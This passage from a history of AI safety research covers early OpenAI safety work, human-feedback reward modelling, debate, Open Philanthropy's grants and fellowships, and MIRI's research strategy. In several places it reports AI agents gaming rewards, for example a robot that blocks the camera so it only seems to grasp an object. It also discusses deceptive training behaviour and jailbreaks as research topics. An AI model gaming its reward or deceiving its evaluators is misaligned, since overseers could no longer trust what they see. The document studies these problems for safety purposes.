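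### A team of two

Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, a few weeks after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. He told Robert Wiblin in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) that he joined because the lab had very talented researchers and he could think about safety there alongside ongoing AI research. Christiano joined by early 2017. In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 employees. A third safety researcher was about to start, and Amodei put the number doing technical safety work at three or four. By November, when TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) appeared, he was team lead for safety research. Geoffrey Irving was working with Amodei and Christiano by May 2018.

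Amodei said most of his colleagues thought AI safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. When he and Christiano showed them a first result, some were persuaded. Others said it was just machine learning and had no obvious connection to AGI. Amodei admitted that they might be right, in which case he would have done some ordinary research and would have to work on safety later. He found that acceptable, and he thought an early start would be very valuable if they were wrong.

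Amodei's work at OpenAI gave him examples of agents going wrong. The lab had built Universe, a software platform on which AI agents could play thousands of computer games. In one boat-racing game, players score points by hitting targets along the course. An agent found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race. Amodei had also hoped to train agents on one racing game and watch how they went wrong in another, but Universe had technical problems and OpenAI was already moving away from it.

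### Reasons for working inside a lab

According to Amodei, OpenAI's general view was that safety researchers have to be at the forefront of AI, and that people at the forefront are better able to build safety into the final system. Christiano gave the second claim more weight in a 2018 interview. He thought researchers needed to be somewhere with reasonably good machine learning to develop alignment methods, but not necessarily at the leading lab. However, he thought a lab would use those methods only if people who had made alignment their career helped to build the system.

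Christiano hoped that as dangerous AI came closer, safety researchers could move to whichever labs were building it, and that those labs would by then be looking to recruit them. So he did not think researchers had to guess long in advance which lab would build it first. This plan depends on the leading lab wanting their help when it has the most to lose by slowing down.

In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), the blogger Jeff Kaufman asked Amodei why anyone needed altruistic reasons to do such work, since companies also want AI systems to do what people intend. Amodei answered that research on safety and on understanding how systems reach their answers is useful now but more useful in the long run, so companies will tend to do too little of it. He also said there were many more promising research directions than researchers, and that people's interests heavily influenced which ones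 they explored. He worried that AI would get good at making predictions and taking actions before anyone had much practice in giving it complicated goals.

Amodei wanted safety research to be worth doing even for someone who didn't care about long-term risks, because practical results would show whether it worked. He told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI down and that his work might even speed it up, though probably not by much. Wiblin added that OpenAI was cooperating closely with DeepMind so that the two would share safety research and not race to release systems before showing that the systems were safe.

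Amodei was also less worried than MIRI. He thought AGI could in principle destroy humanity, but unlike MIRI, he didn't think this was the likely outcome. He thought there was maybe a better than even chance that it would become clear how to make AGI safe as people got closer to building it. He compared safety research to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire. Someone with this view has much less reason to object to working at a lab that advances AI than someone who expects disaster by default.

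### Learning from human preferences

The team published its first major result in June 2017. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI worked with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind to train an agent to do things that people can recognise but can't easily describe in code, such as a backflip.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the reward modelling on which Leike and Legg later based their longer-term plan at DeepMind. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. The reward model learns from these choices while the agent trains on its predictions. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

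P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the reward model scores the first clip 2 and the second clip 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the model to score clips like it higher. People mostly compare pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, so they need to judge less than 1% of what the agent does.

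| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear progress on most, but the agent never passed the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The robot repeatedly flips and lands upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | The robot learned to do it |
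| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Mostly worked, but changes of background confused the agent |

Teaching the backflip with human feedback took less than an hour of a person's time. Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray reported in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that a reward function they had spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip. Human feedback had also become cheap. Christiano and his colleagues estimated that an Atari game would require about $36 of labour at the American minimum wage and about $25 of computing.

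The method had two weaknesses that matter for safety. If people gave all their feedback at the start, the agent could exploit gaps in what the reward model had learned. In Pong, for example, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same rally went on forever. The agent could also fool the person judging it. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. They had to notice the trick first, which would be harder with an agent that was better at deceiving them.

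OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. This supports Amodei's expectation that safety research could be useful in its own right, but it also means his team's best-known work helped turn language models into a product.

### Debate

In May 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei described in *AI safety via debate* how two AI agents could debate a question too hard for their human judge. The agents take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one has said the most useful true things. If one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, the first might point out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second could reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point on which the argument ends, not compare every possible destination.

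The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this is true of real debates, but they gave a mathematical example in which it is. Suppose an agent states how many prime numbers there are below 2⁶⁴, then has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong one, the agent has to split that count in two, and so on. After 64 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can easily check.

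They also proved a general version. A judge limited to quick calculations can directly check answers to problems in the class NP. With help from two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

"AI safety via debate" reported only one experiment, in which the judge was a neural network rather than a person. The network had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and two agents argued for different answers by choosing which pixels to reveal. This raised the network's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when only four pixels were shown. The agents could not lie about the pixels themselves, so the test was easier than a debate in words.

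The mathematics also assumed an honest debater with an unrealistic amount of computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced new rules under which an honest debater needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest one with vastly more computing power. Researchers are still studying the method, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came from a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

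### Musk and the golden jackass

OpenAI's safety staff feared a race to build AGI, and in February 2018 several of them raised this concern with Elon Musk in front of nearly the whole company. Joshua Achiam, who had joined OpenAI as an intern in September 2017 and is now its chief futurist, described the meeting in May 2026 when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders.

As Musk was leaving OpenAI's board, he told 50 or 60 employees that Tesla would speed up its own AI work and might recruit engineers who would otherwise join OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's report of the testimony. He was also unhappy that OpenAI was not overtaking DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. Several safety researchers asked what would happen if he started a race, and Achiam then told him that racing to build AGI was unsafe. Achiam testified that Musk called him a "jackass".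 The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

Musk remembered it differently, testifying that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass" but had not called anyone a jackass, according to Lopatto (2026). Achiam is not a neutral witness either, since he was testifying for OpenAI and owned more than $10 million of its shares. OpenAI's lawyers used the story to undermine Musk's reputation as an advocate of AI safety. The judge did not admit the trophy into evidence. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that she later dismissed Musk's claims, but that did not settle who was right about the insult.

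The trophy is still good evidence that Achiam's colleagues, including Amodei, admired him for speaking up. It is weaker evidence of how much safety staff could influence the lab, because Musk was already leaving. Sam Altman testified that Musk's departure raised morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

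### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a partnership

The $30 million grant began when OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a bigger arrangement in which it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked, and Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. Per year, this was 20 times as much as the 2016 grant to MIRI and about nine times as much as the first grant to CHAI.

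Most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought the money would probably do some good directly, but justified the grant mainly by the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It wanted a close relationship with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Such a lab could give safety researchers a good place to work and make their subject more respectable. It would also help shape policy if transformative AI seemed near. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met these criteria, and DeepMind already had funding from Google.

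The argument for the grant was strongest if transformative AI came within 20 years. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important in that case, with far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risks. Open Philanthropy's staff found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and they preferred being well placed to react to events over committing the money to one line of research. They were also less worried that OpenAI would depend on them too much, because it had other large donors.

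Karnofsky and one other board member were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research wherever it looked promising, serious analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to strengthen OpenAI's ties with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might be dangerous, because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. OpenAI had since published material closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It still expected disagreements to arise, and thought that different starting assumptions would make the partnership more useful.

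Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years. Each review would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's actions or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI groups. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing the risks of AI, or at least whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

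The grant page also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisors to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs, and two of those advisors worked at OpenAI. The advisors were right about the labs, but it mattered more whether a friendly board member could make OpenAI safer, and the people closest to the decision had personal reasons to be optimistic about that.

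### Hoffman's objection

In April 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but Hoffman thought the low price was a bad sign. He argued that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

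One reader replied that OpenAI already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it had no obvious need for Open Philanthropy's approval. She also objected to the idea that supporting one organisation devalues the others. Hoffman answered that he worried less about people who already knew the subject than about someone who came to it a year later, saw OpenAI next to MIRI on a list of AI safety grants, and took this as an endorsement.

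Another reader pointed out that pledges are not cash, so $30 million might be a large share of what OpenAI could spend. Hoffman thought this would make the grant worse, because the money would then substantially enlarge an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy wanted to learn about funding safety research, it could fund some.

The second reader was right about the money. OpenAI had raised only about $130 million in donations by 2019, so the $30 million grant was worth nearly a quarter of that total. Musk, OpenAI's best-known backer, gave $38 million in all. The grant's size weakens Hoffman's argument that OpenAI must have wanted something other than cash, but strengthens his complaint that Open Philanthropy was paying for faster AI.

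That complaint depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. In a later interview, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have taken its place. This is plausible for 2017, when few labs had a safety team, but it doesn't address the charge that another well-funded lab would put more pressure on everyone to hurry.

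### The end of the board seat

Karnofsky stayed on the board for more than a year after the three-year grant ended. According to Loeber's *A timeline of the OpenAI board*, he resigned in autumn 2021 because of a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping her brother start a rival lab, Anthropic. Their relationship was one of the ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. Karnofsky went to work at Anthropic in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and helped with its safety policy.

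It is hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Good Ventures' grants, later wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was not sure what more he could legally say in public, and added that it is hard to show what any one board member changed. His account describes Karnofsky's efforts, whereas Open Philanthropy had said it would look for concrete differences in what OpenAI did.

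Moskovitz also put the chance that OpenAI would not have existed without the grant at effectively zero. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier and so created its for-profit company before 2019. Other early donors might also have given more. One critic replied that AI research depends partly on luck and that a lab with less money can run fewer experiments, so OpenAI might have run out of funds before it produced anything impressive enough to attract a large investor.

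Moskovitz is probably right that OpenAI would have survived without the grant, since its rich backers had pledged far more than they had paid. But that addresses only the objection about money, and Hoffman had also warned about the endorsement. One defender of the grant thought the people it might have encouraged to work at OpenAI mattered much more than the $30 million. This defender guessed that employees with effective altruist motives had made advanced AI arrive six months to three years sooner, though most would have worked there without the grant. The defender still thought that having them at OpenAI was probably good on balance.

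## Grants to machine learning professors and PhD students, 2017–2022

In 2017, Open Philanthropy began to carry out Dewey's plan for universities. It paid professors with respected machine learning groups to spend part of their time on safety, and in 2018 it started a fellowship for PhD students. Its three main grants to professors in 2017 came to about $5.2 million, roughly a sixth of what it gave OpenAI that year.

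### The first professors

Percy Liang at Stanford, who already had a grant from FLI's 2015 round, first received $25,000 to give him time to discuss a larger grant. He was awarded the larger grant in May 2017, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*. The grant was worth $1,337,600 over four years and paid for Liang and about three graduate students. At roughly $330,000 a year, it was more than five times the size of a typical FLI project.

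Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work. He wanted to protect machine learning systems against attacks, check that their software was correct, make them detect when their answers were uncertain, and let people give them goals in ordinary language. He believed that experiments could show progress on all of these. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks, though that would be much harder to measure.

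Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which of these problems mattered most, but it attributed this to differing intuitions and left him free to set his own agenda. Liang had once persuaded Dewey, who was initially doubtful, that a line of research was useful. Open Philanthropy planned to check in with him roughly every six months, and to decide on renewal by asking its technical advisors about the research and looking at how many students had entered the field.

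In October 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $1,450,016 to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley for a four-year project with four graduate students. Levine and Dragan, like Liang, would each spend about 20% of their time on the project. They planned to study how robots misbehave when their designers specify the wrong objective. Open Philanthropy wanted technical progress, and it also wanted top researchers to work on safety so that younger researchers would follow.

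This second aim mattered most at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Mila), led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In July 2017, Mila received $2.4 million over four years. Of this, $1.6 million went to Bengio and his co-investigators, and $800,000 went to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Open Philanthropy (2017) believed that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in Bengio's lab before moving to other universities or companies.

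Mila did not badly need the money, but Bengio estimated that he could make good use of another $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him that amount. Some of Open Philanthropy's advisors had reservations about his plans. He still had a lot of freedom, because Open Philanthropy expected to end its support if he spent half or more of the money on research it did not find promising.

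In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one reader recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier. The reader credited a recent FLI conference with changing his mind. If the reader was right, the grant supported an interest Bengio already had.

Two more Berkeley grants followed. In November 2018 Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar received $1,145,000 to study whether generative models, which learn to produce data such as images, could make AI systems more robust and easier to interpret. In December 2019 Jacob Steinhardt, by then a Berkeley professor, received $1,111,000. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, he would pay students to work on robustness, on learning people's values and on combining the preferences of different people. Steinhardt had been one of the four technical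 advisors who informed Open Philanthropy's choice of machine learning in 2016.

### Adversarial robustness

A model can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause errors. A model is adversarially robust if it also does well on these.

Suppose a program decides whether a picture shows a cat. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above 0. One picture of a cat scores 1. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by 0.02, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 0.02. But an attacker who knows the weights can move every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the total. The total then falls by 2 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02) to −1, and the program gives the wrong answer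 about a picture that looks almost the same to a person.

Testing with random noise would never have revealed the problem. Ordinary training has the same blind spot, because it reduces the average error on the examples it is given. A common way to train a robust model is to choose weights θ that minimise

average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ no larger than ε ]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer and L measures the error. For each example, the training procedure searches for the small change to x that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that changed example.

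Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $100,000 for research on machine learning security by Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramer. Work in this field tests how badly a trained model can perform. Open Philanthropy thought this was a promising way to make sure that models were "doing the right thing" in general, not just on familiar examples, and described the gift as a "small nudge" to the field.

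Larger grants followed around 2021. Open Philanthropy gave MIT $1,430,000 over three years for Aleksander Madry's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It also gave $330,000 each to support David Wagner at Berkeley, Dawn Song at Berkeley and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. Four researchers earlier in their careers also received three-year grants. Good Ventures lists $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford received $330,792, Cihang Xie at Santa Cruz $265,000 and Robin Jia at the University of Southern California $320,000. The eight grants total about $4.1 million.

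This research is relevant to long-term risk because an agent in training can act much like an attacker. In the 2017 experiments on human preferences, for example, agents found behaviour that their reward model scored too highly. A more capable agent will find more of the reward model's mistakes.

Most adversarial examples make a system fail at its task, such as by mislabeling a cat. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. An image classifier that resists every small change to an image's pixels does little to solve that problem, so the case for these grants depended on whether the methods and researchers would later move to more relevant systems.

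### A fellowship for any topic in AI

The Open Phil AI Fellowship gave PhD students a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research expenses each year, and Open Philanthropy also paid their tuition and fees. Support lasted until the end of the fifth year of the PhD, and students in any country could apply, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Bergal (2021) added in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* that students who already had funding could apply if the programme's mission and community appealed to them.

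| Class | Fellows | Approximate cost | Applicants | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1.245 million | Over 180 | Under 4% |
| 2019 | 8 | $2.325 million | Over 175 | Under 5% |
| 2020 | 10 | $2.3 million | Over 380 | Under 3% |
| 2021 | 4 | $1.0 million | 397 | 1% |
| 2022 | 11 | $1.84 million | Not stated | Not stated |

The table uses Open Philanthropy's figures, but the 2021 figure is probably wrong. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* gives the number of fellows as four but profiles five people, and Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1.3 million. With that correction, the programme supported 41 students for about $9 million. The large 2022 class was relatively cheap partly because FLI paid half the cost of five fellows.

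Applicants did not have to be working on safety already. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists the criteria as academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. Fellows could decide for themselves which research was most valuable. Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year to discuss their work with one another and other researchers who shared their interests.

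The early classes were varied. Felix Berkenkamp wanted robots to learn safely in uncertain conditions, and Ruth Fong studied what happens inside neural networks. Noam Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. In the next class, Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, and in 2020 Cody Coleman was trying to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce. Gomez's and Coleman's topics would ordinarily be called capabilities research.

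Open Philanthropy could defend these choices on the grounds that it was selecting people, and that a student who understood how to scale neural networks might later be very useful to safety research. But the student would have to change direction, and the fellowship's terms did not require this.

### The 2021 request for proposals

In autumn 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that used deep learning. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years, but Beckstead and Bergal asked applicants to explain how success would reduce the chance that power-seeking AI systems took control of the future away from people, and promised to examine these explanations critically. These requirements were much more specific than in 2017, when Liang and Bengio did not have to pass such a test.

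Beckstead and Bergal were worried about AI systems built from large neural networks and trained with human feedback. People might be unable to judge complicated behaviour, or an AI might deceive them. A system could also behave well in training and then use its skills to pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. In the worst case, it would deliberately behave well in training so that people would deploy it. Yudkowsky had predicted similar failures.

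The request covered four research directions:

- Measuring risks such as reward hacking, and forecasting how they will change as AI systems improve.
- Improving human feedback, so that people can train AI on tasks that are too difficult or slow for them to judge unaided.
- Interpretability, which means working out what the parts of a neural network do, ideally by translating them into algorithms people can understand.
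- Making AI truthful, so that it avoids false statements, and honest, so that it accurately reports what it believes.

The list left out agent foundations, which does not use deep learning. It also did not include adversarial robustness as a separate direction, so a proposal to defend image classifiers would have needed a convincing link to one of the four listed.

In April 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded $16.6 million, nearly twice the cost of all five fellowship classes. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks. The remaining recipient, Chelsea Finn at Stanford, is listed under "other". All but one of the 24 were at universities or similar academic institutes.

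Most of the academics FLI funded in 2015 could describe their projects without mentioning the risk of humans losing control of AI. In 2021, established professors at Columbia, Stanford, Berkeley and MIT were willing to answer a request for proposals that focused on that risk. Some may have applied mainly for the money, but the subject's reputation no longer seemed bad enough to deter them.

In a 2025 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million for work in 21 areas and listed adversarial machine learning first. By then the category included research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. This is some evidence that the earlier robustness grants were well chosen, since their general subject turned out to matter for the most capable AI systems. It doesn't show that work on images produced good defences for language models.

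### What became of the grantees

Open Philanthropy kept supporting several of the first professors. In 2021 it gave Liang another $1.5 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, which reproduces the grant description. In July 2024 he received $2,937,000 for a benchmark that tests how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. This work addresses a recognised danger of advanced AI much more directly than most of his 2017 topics did.

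Steinhardt's lab received $2,587,634 in May 2025 to buy computing power for safety research, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. In February 2025, $775,000 had gone to the Berkeley lab of Dragan, who had also helped lead Google DeepMind's safety team. Mila received another $2 million over two years for safety research. These renewals show that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but it was judging its own earlier choices.

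Bengio later became one of the most prominent scientists warning about advanced AI, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs. He has said that ChatGPT made him take the danger much more seriously in 2023, six years after the Mila grant. The grant may have made him more receptive, but it probably wasn't the main reason he changed direction.

The evidence is better that the grants helped build a supply of researchers. Aditi Raghunathan, one of Liang's students, joined the first class of fellows in 2018. She became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where Open Philanthropy supported her research in August 2021 and later added $343,235 for work on adversarial examples. Ruth Fong, from the same class, moved to Princeton and received funding for interpretability research in 2022. David Krueger, who was Bengio's student when Mila received its grant, was a professor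 at Cambridge by 2022. He received a grant in that year's round and supervised two of the 2022 fellows.

Several fellows later did safety work outside universities. Dan Hendrycks (2020) and Adam Gleave (2022) lead safety nonprofits, Ethan Perez (2020) went on to lead safety research at Anthropic, and Collin Burns (2021) worked on alignment at OpenAI. According to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, Johannes Treutlein (2022) has worked at Anthropic since 2024, testing whether its alignment methods hold up. Smitha Milli (2019) went to Meta and moved further from safety.

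Other fellows helped build more capable AI. Gomez co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models, and Brown joined OpenAI, where he worked on models that reason at length before answering. These cases are too few to estimate a success rate for all 41 fellows, especially since safety organisations are more likely to publicise the fellows who joined them.

### Did the money pay for relabelled work?

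Open Philanthropy had suspected some of FLI's grantees of relabeling existing research, and its own grants are open to the same objection. Several of the professors were already studying adversarial robustness. Liang's interest in systems that can detect when their answers are unreliable was close to the project FLI had funded in 2015. Mila was already well funded, and Open Philanthropy welcomed fellowship applications from students who had other funding.

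The objection is weaker for grants that paid for additional students. Liang's grant supported about three, and Levine and Dragan's supported four. Even if a professor's own research changed little, those students spent years on problems that Open Philanthropy cared about. But such successful groups could often find money for students elsewhere, and then the grant mainly freed up funds for something else.

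The fellows' descriptions of their research changed between 2018 and 2022. None of the seven 2018 profiles mentions aligning AI with human values or preferences, but at least six of the eleven in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* do. Some of this may be fashion, since "alignment" had become a more familiar word, but the topics were also more specific. Treutlein, for example, was investigating whether a trained model might develop its own optimisation process, with objectives that fail to carry over to new situations.

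This made relabelling less likely, but it also made it less clear that the fellowships changed what people worked on. At least five of the 2022 fellows had already studied or worked at CHAI, so they hardly needed a fellowship to interest them in alignment. Hendrycks was also working towards safe AI when he was selected. Funding a student like Gomez gave Open Philanthropy a better chance of changing someone's direction, but also a greater chance of paying for capabilities research. The most visible successes were mostly people who already cared about safety, which suggests that the grants did more to help such people continue than to persuade others to join them.

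### From five-year fellowships to ten-week programmes

The 2022 class was the last in Open Philanthropy's Open Phil AI Fellowship. Much of the training of new safety researchers has since moved to short research programmes with mentors. The best known is MATS, which began in late 2021. Open Philanthropy gave it money for several early cohorts, including $1,240,840 for the fourth.

Open Philanthropy's fellows chose their own topics and stayed with their university supervisors. A MATS fellow instead works on a safety project with an experienced researcher, often from a leading lab. The autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks. It paid fellows $5,000 a month and covered housing, meals and $8,000 a month of computing. MATS accepts technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning. Many fellows can continue for another 6 to 12 months.

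These programmes train far more people. By August 2026, more than 527 researchers had been through MATS, about 13 times the number of Open Phil AI Fellows. The programmes are still selective, and MATS made only around 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort, for which about 2,200 people applied. A short programme also suits people who expect transformative AI soon, because a student who started a five-year PhD in 2022 would not finish until 2027.

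According to MATS, 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. But MATS attracts people who already want such jobs, and some would have found them anyway. The 123 respondents to a 2025 MATS alumni survey were also probably more engaged and successful than other alumni, according to an analysis of the survey. Some alumni have gone into capabilities research, including one in an earlier MATS survey who was on the Anthropic team that handles pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

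Leading labs now run their own programmes. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's four-month fellowship since early 2025, and applicants need neither a PhD nor published papers. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. OpenAI opened a similar fellowship in 2026. Its fellows get mentors and a stipend but no access to the company's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

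The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose PhD fellowships date from 2021, takes a very different view of such moves. It wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest. According to its *PhD Fellows*, new fellows must confirm that they know FLI's assessment of leaving to work for certain companies, "even on a safety team". FLI has paused its fellowships to reconsider their direction, so it is not accepting applications in autumn 2026, and it has given no date for reopening them, according to its *Fellowships*.

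## Researchers leave the independent nonprofits, 2017–2020

While Open Philanthropy was paying professors and students to take up safety research, MIRI also had more money than ever. It raised $5,849,500 in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). About 42% of this came in cryptocurrency during that year's boom. One anonymous investor gave $1.01 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $764,970. MIRI used the money to roughly double its research team and look for a way to build AI without the usual methods of machine learning. By the end of 2020, its leaders had lost hope in the project.

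MIRI's senior staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gave DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, as one reason. Within a few months, AlphaGo had gone from unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best, without any big new idea. If AGI was close, it was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time.

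MIRI had found the problems in its 2016 machine learning agenda harder to make progress on than its other work, and it cut the agenda back. Soares thought that an AGI built like the systems of the time would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made such systems much more robust. He wanted a different way to build one.

### AI without gradient descent

In *2018 update*, Soares (2018) described the new programme without giving technical details. It had grown out of separate ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, with a method that would work on just as wide a range of problems and produce systems that people could understand and direct from the start. Soares did not need the new method to be as fast or as easy to use.

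MIRI also hoped to work out parts of thinking in a form that people could understand, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. Its researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that checks whether the parts of a program fit together before the program runs, so they could quickly find out when an idea was inconsistent.

Soares admitted that the new methods would not recognise pictures of cats any time soon, and that most people outside MIRI would probably see no practical use for them. He judged the work by how much "deconfusion" it produced, meaning how far it helped people think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which had confused him as a ten-year-old. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700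 had similar trouble, but later ones found clearer concepts, which students can now learn without being as clever as the people who found them.

Soares thought AI researchers were still confused about alignment. Nobody worries that a chess program will take over the world, partly because it reasons only about a chessboard. Some dangers appear only when an AI reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. It can't require knowing the laws of physics, since ancient people reasoned well without them. Soares thought researchers could not even state the alignment problem precisely until they could answer such questions.

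Deconfusion is hard to measure. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying he felt less confused every week, though he had expected more exciting results by then. People can feel less confused and still be wrong, and outsiders could not see most of the work to check it.

### The argument for secrecy

MIRI began to withhold more of its research in 2017. By late 2018 it kept most new results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. Soares worried that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI.

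The theory might be like interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores an upper and a lower limit for each number so that the user knows how large the error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish anything like it. Or the theory might be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what a particular insight would lead to.

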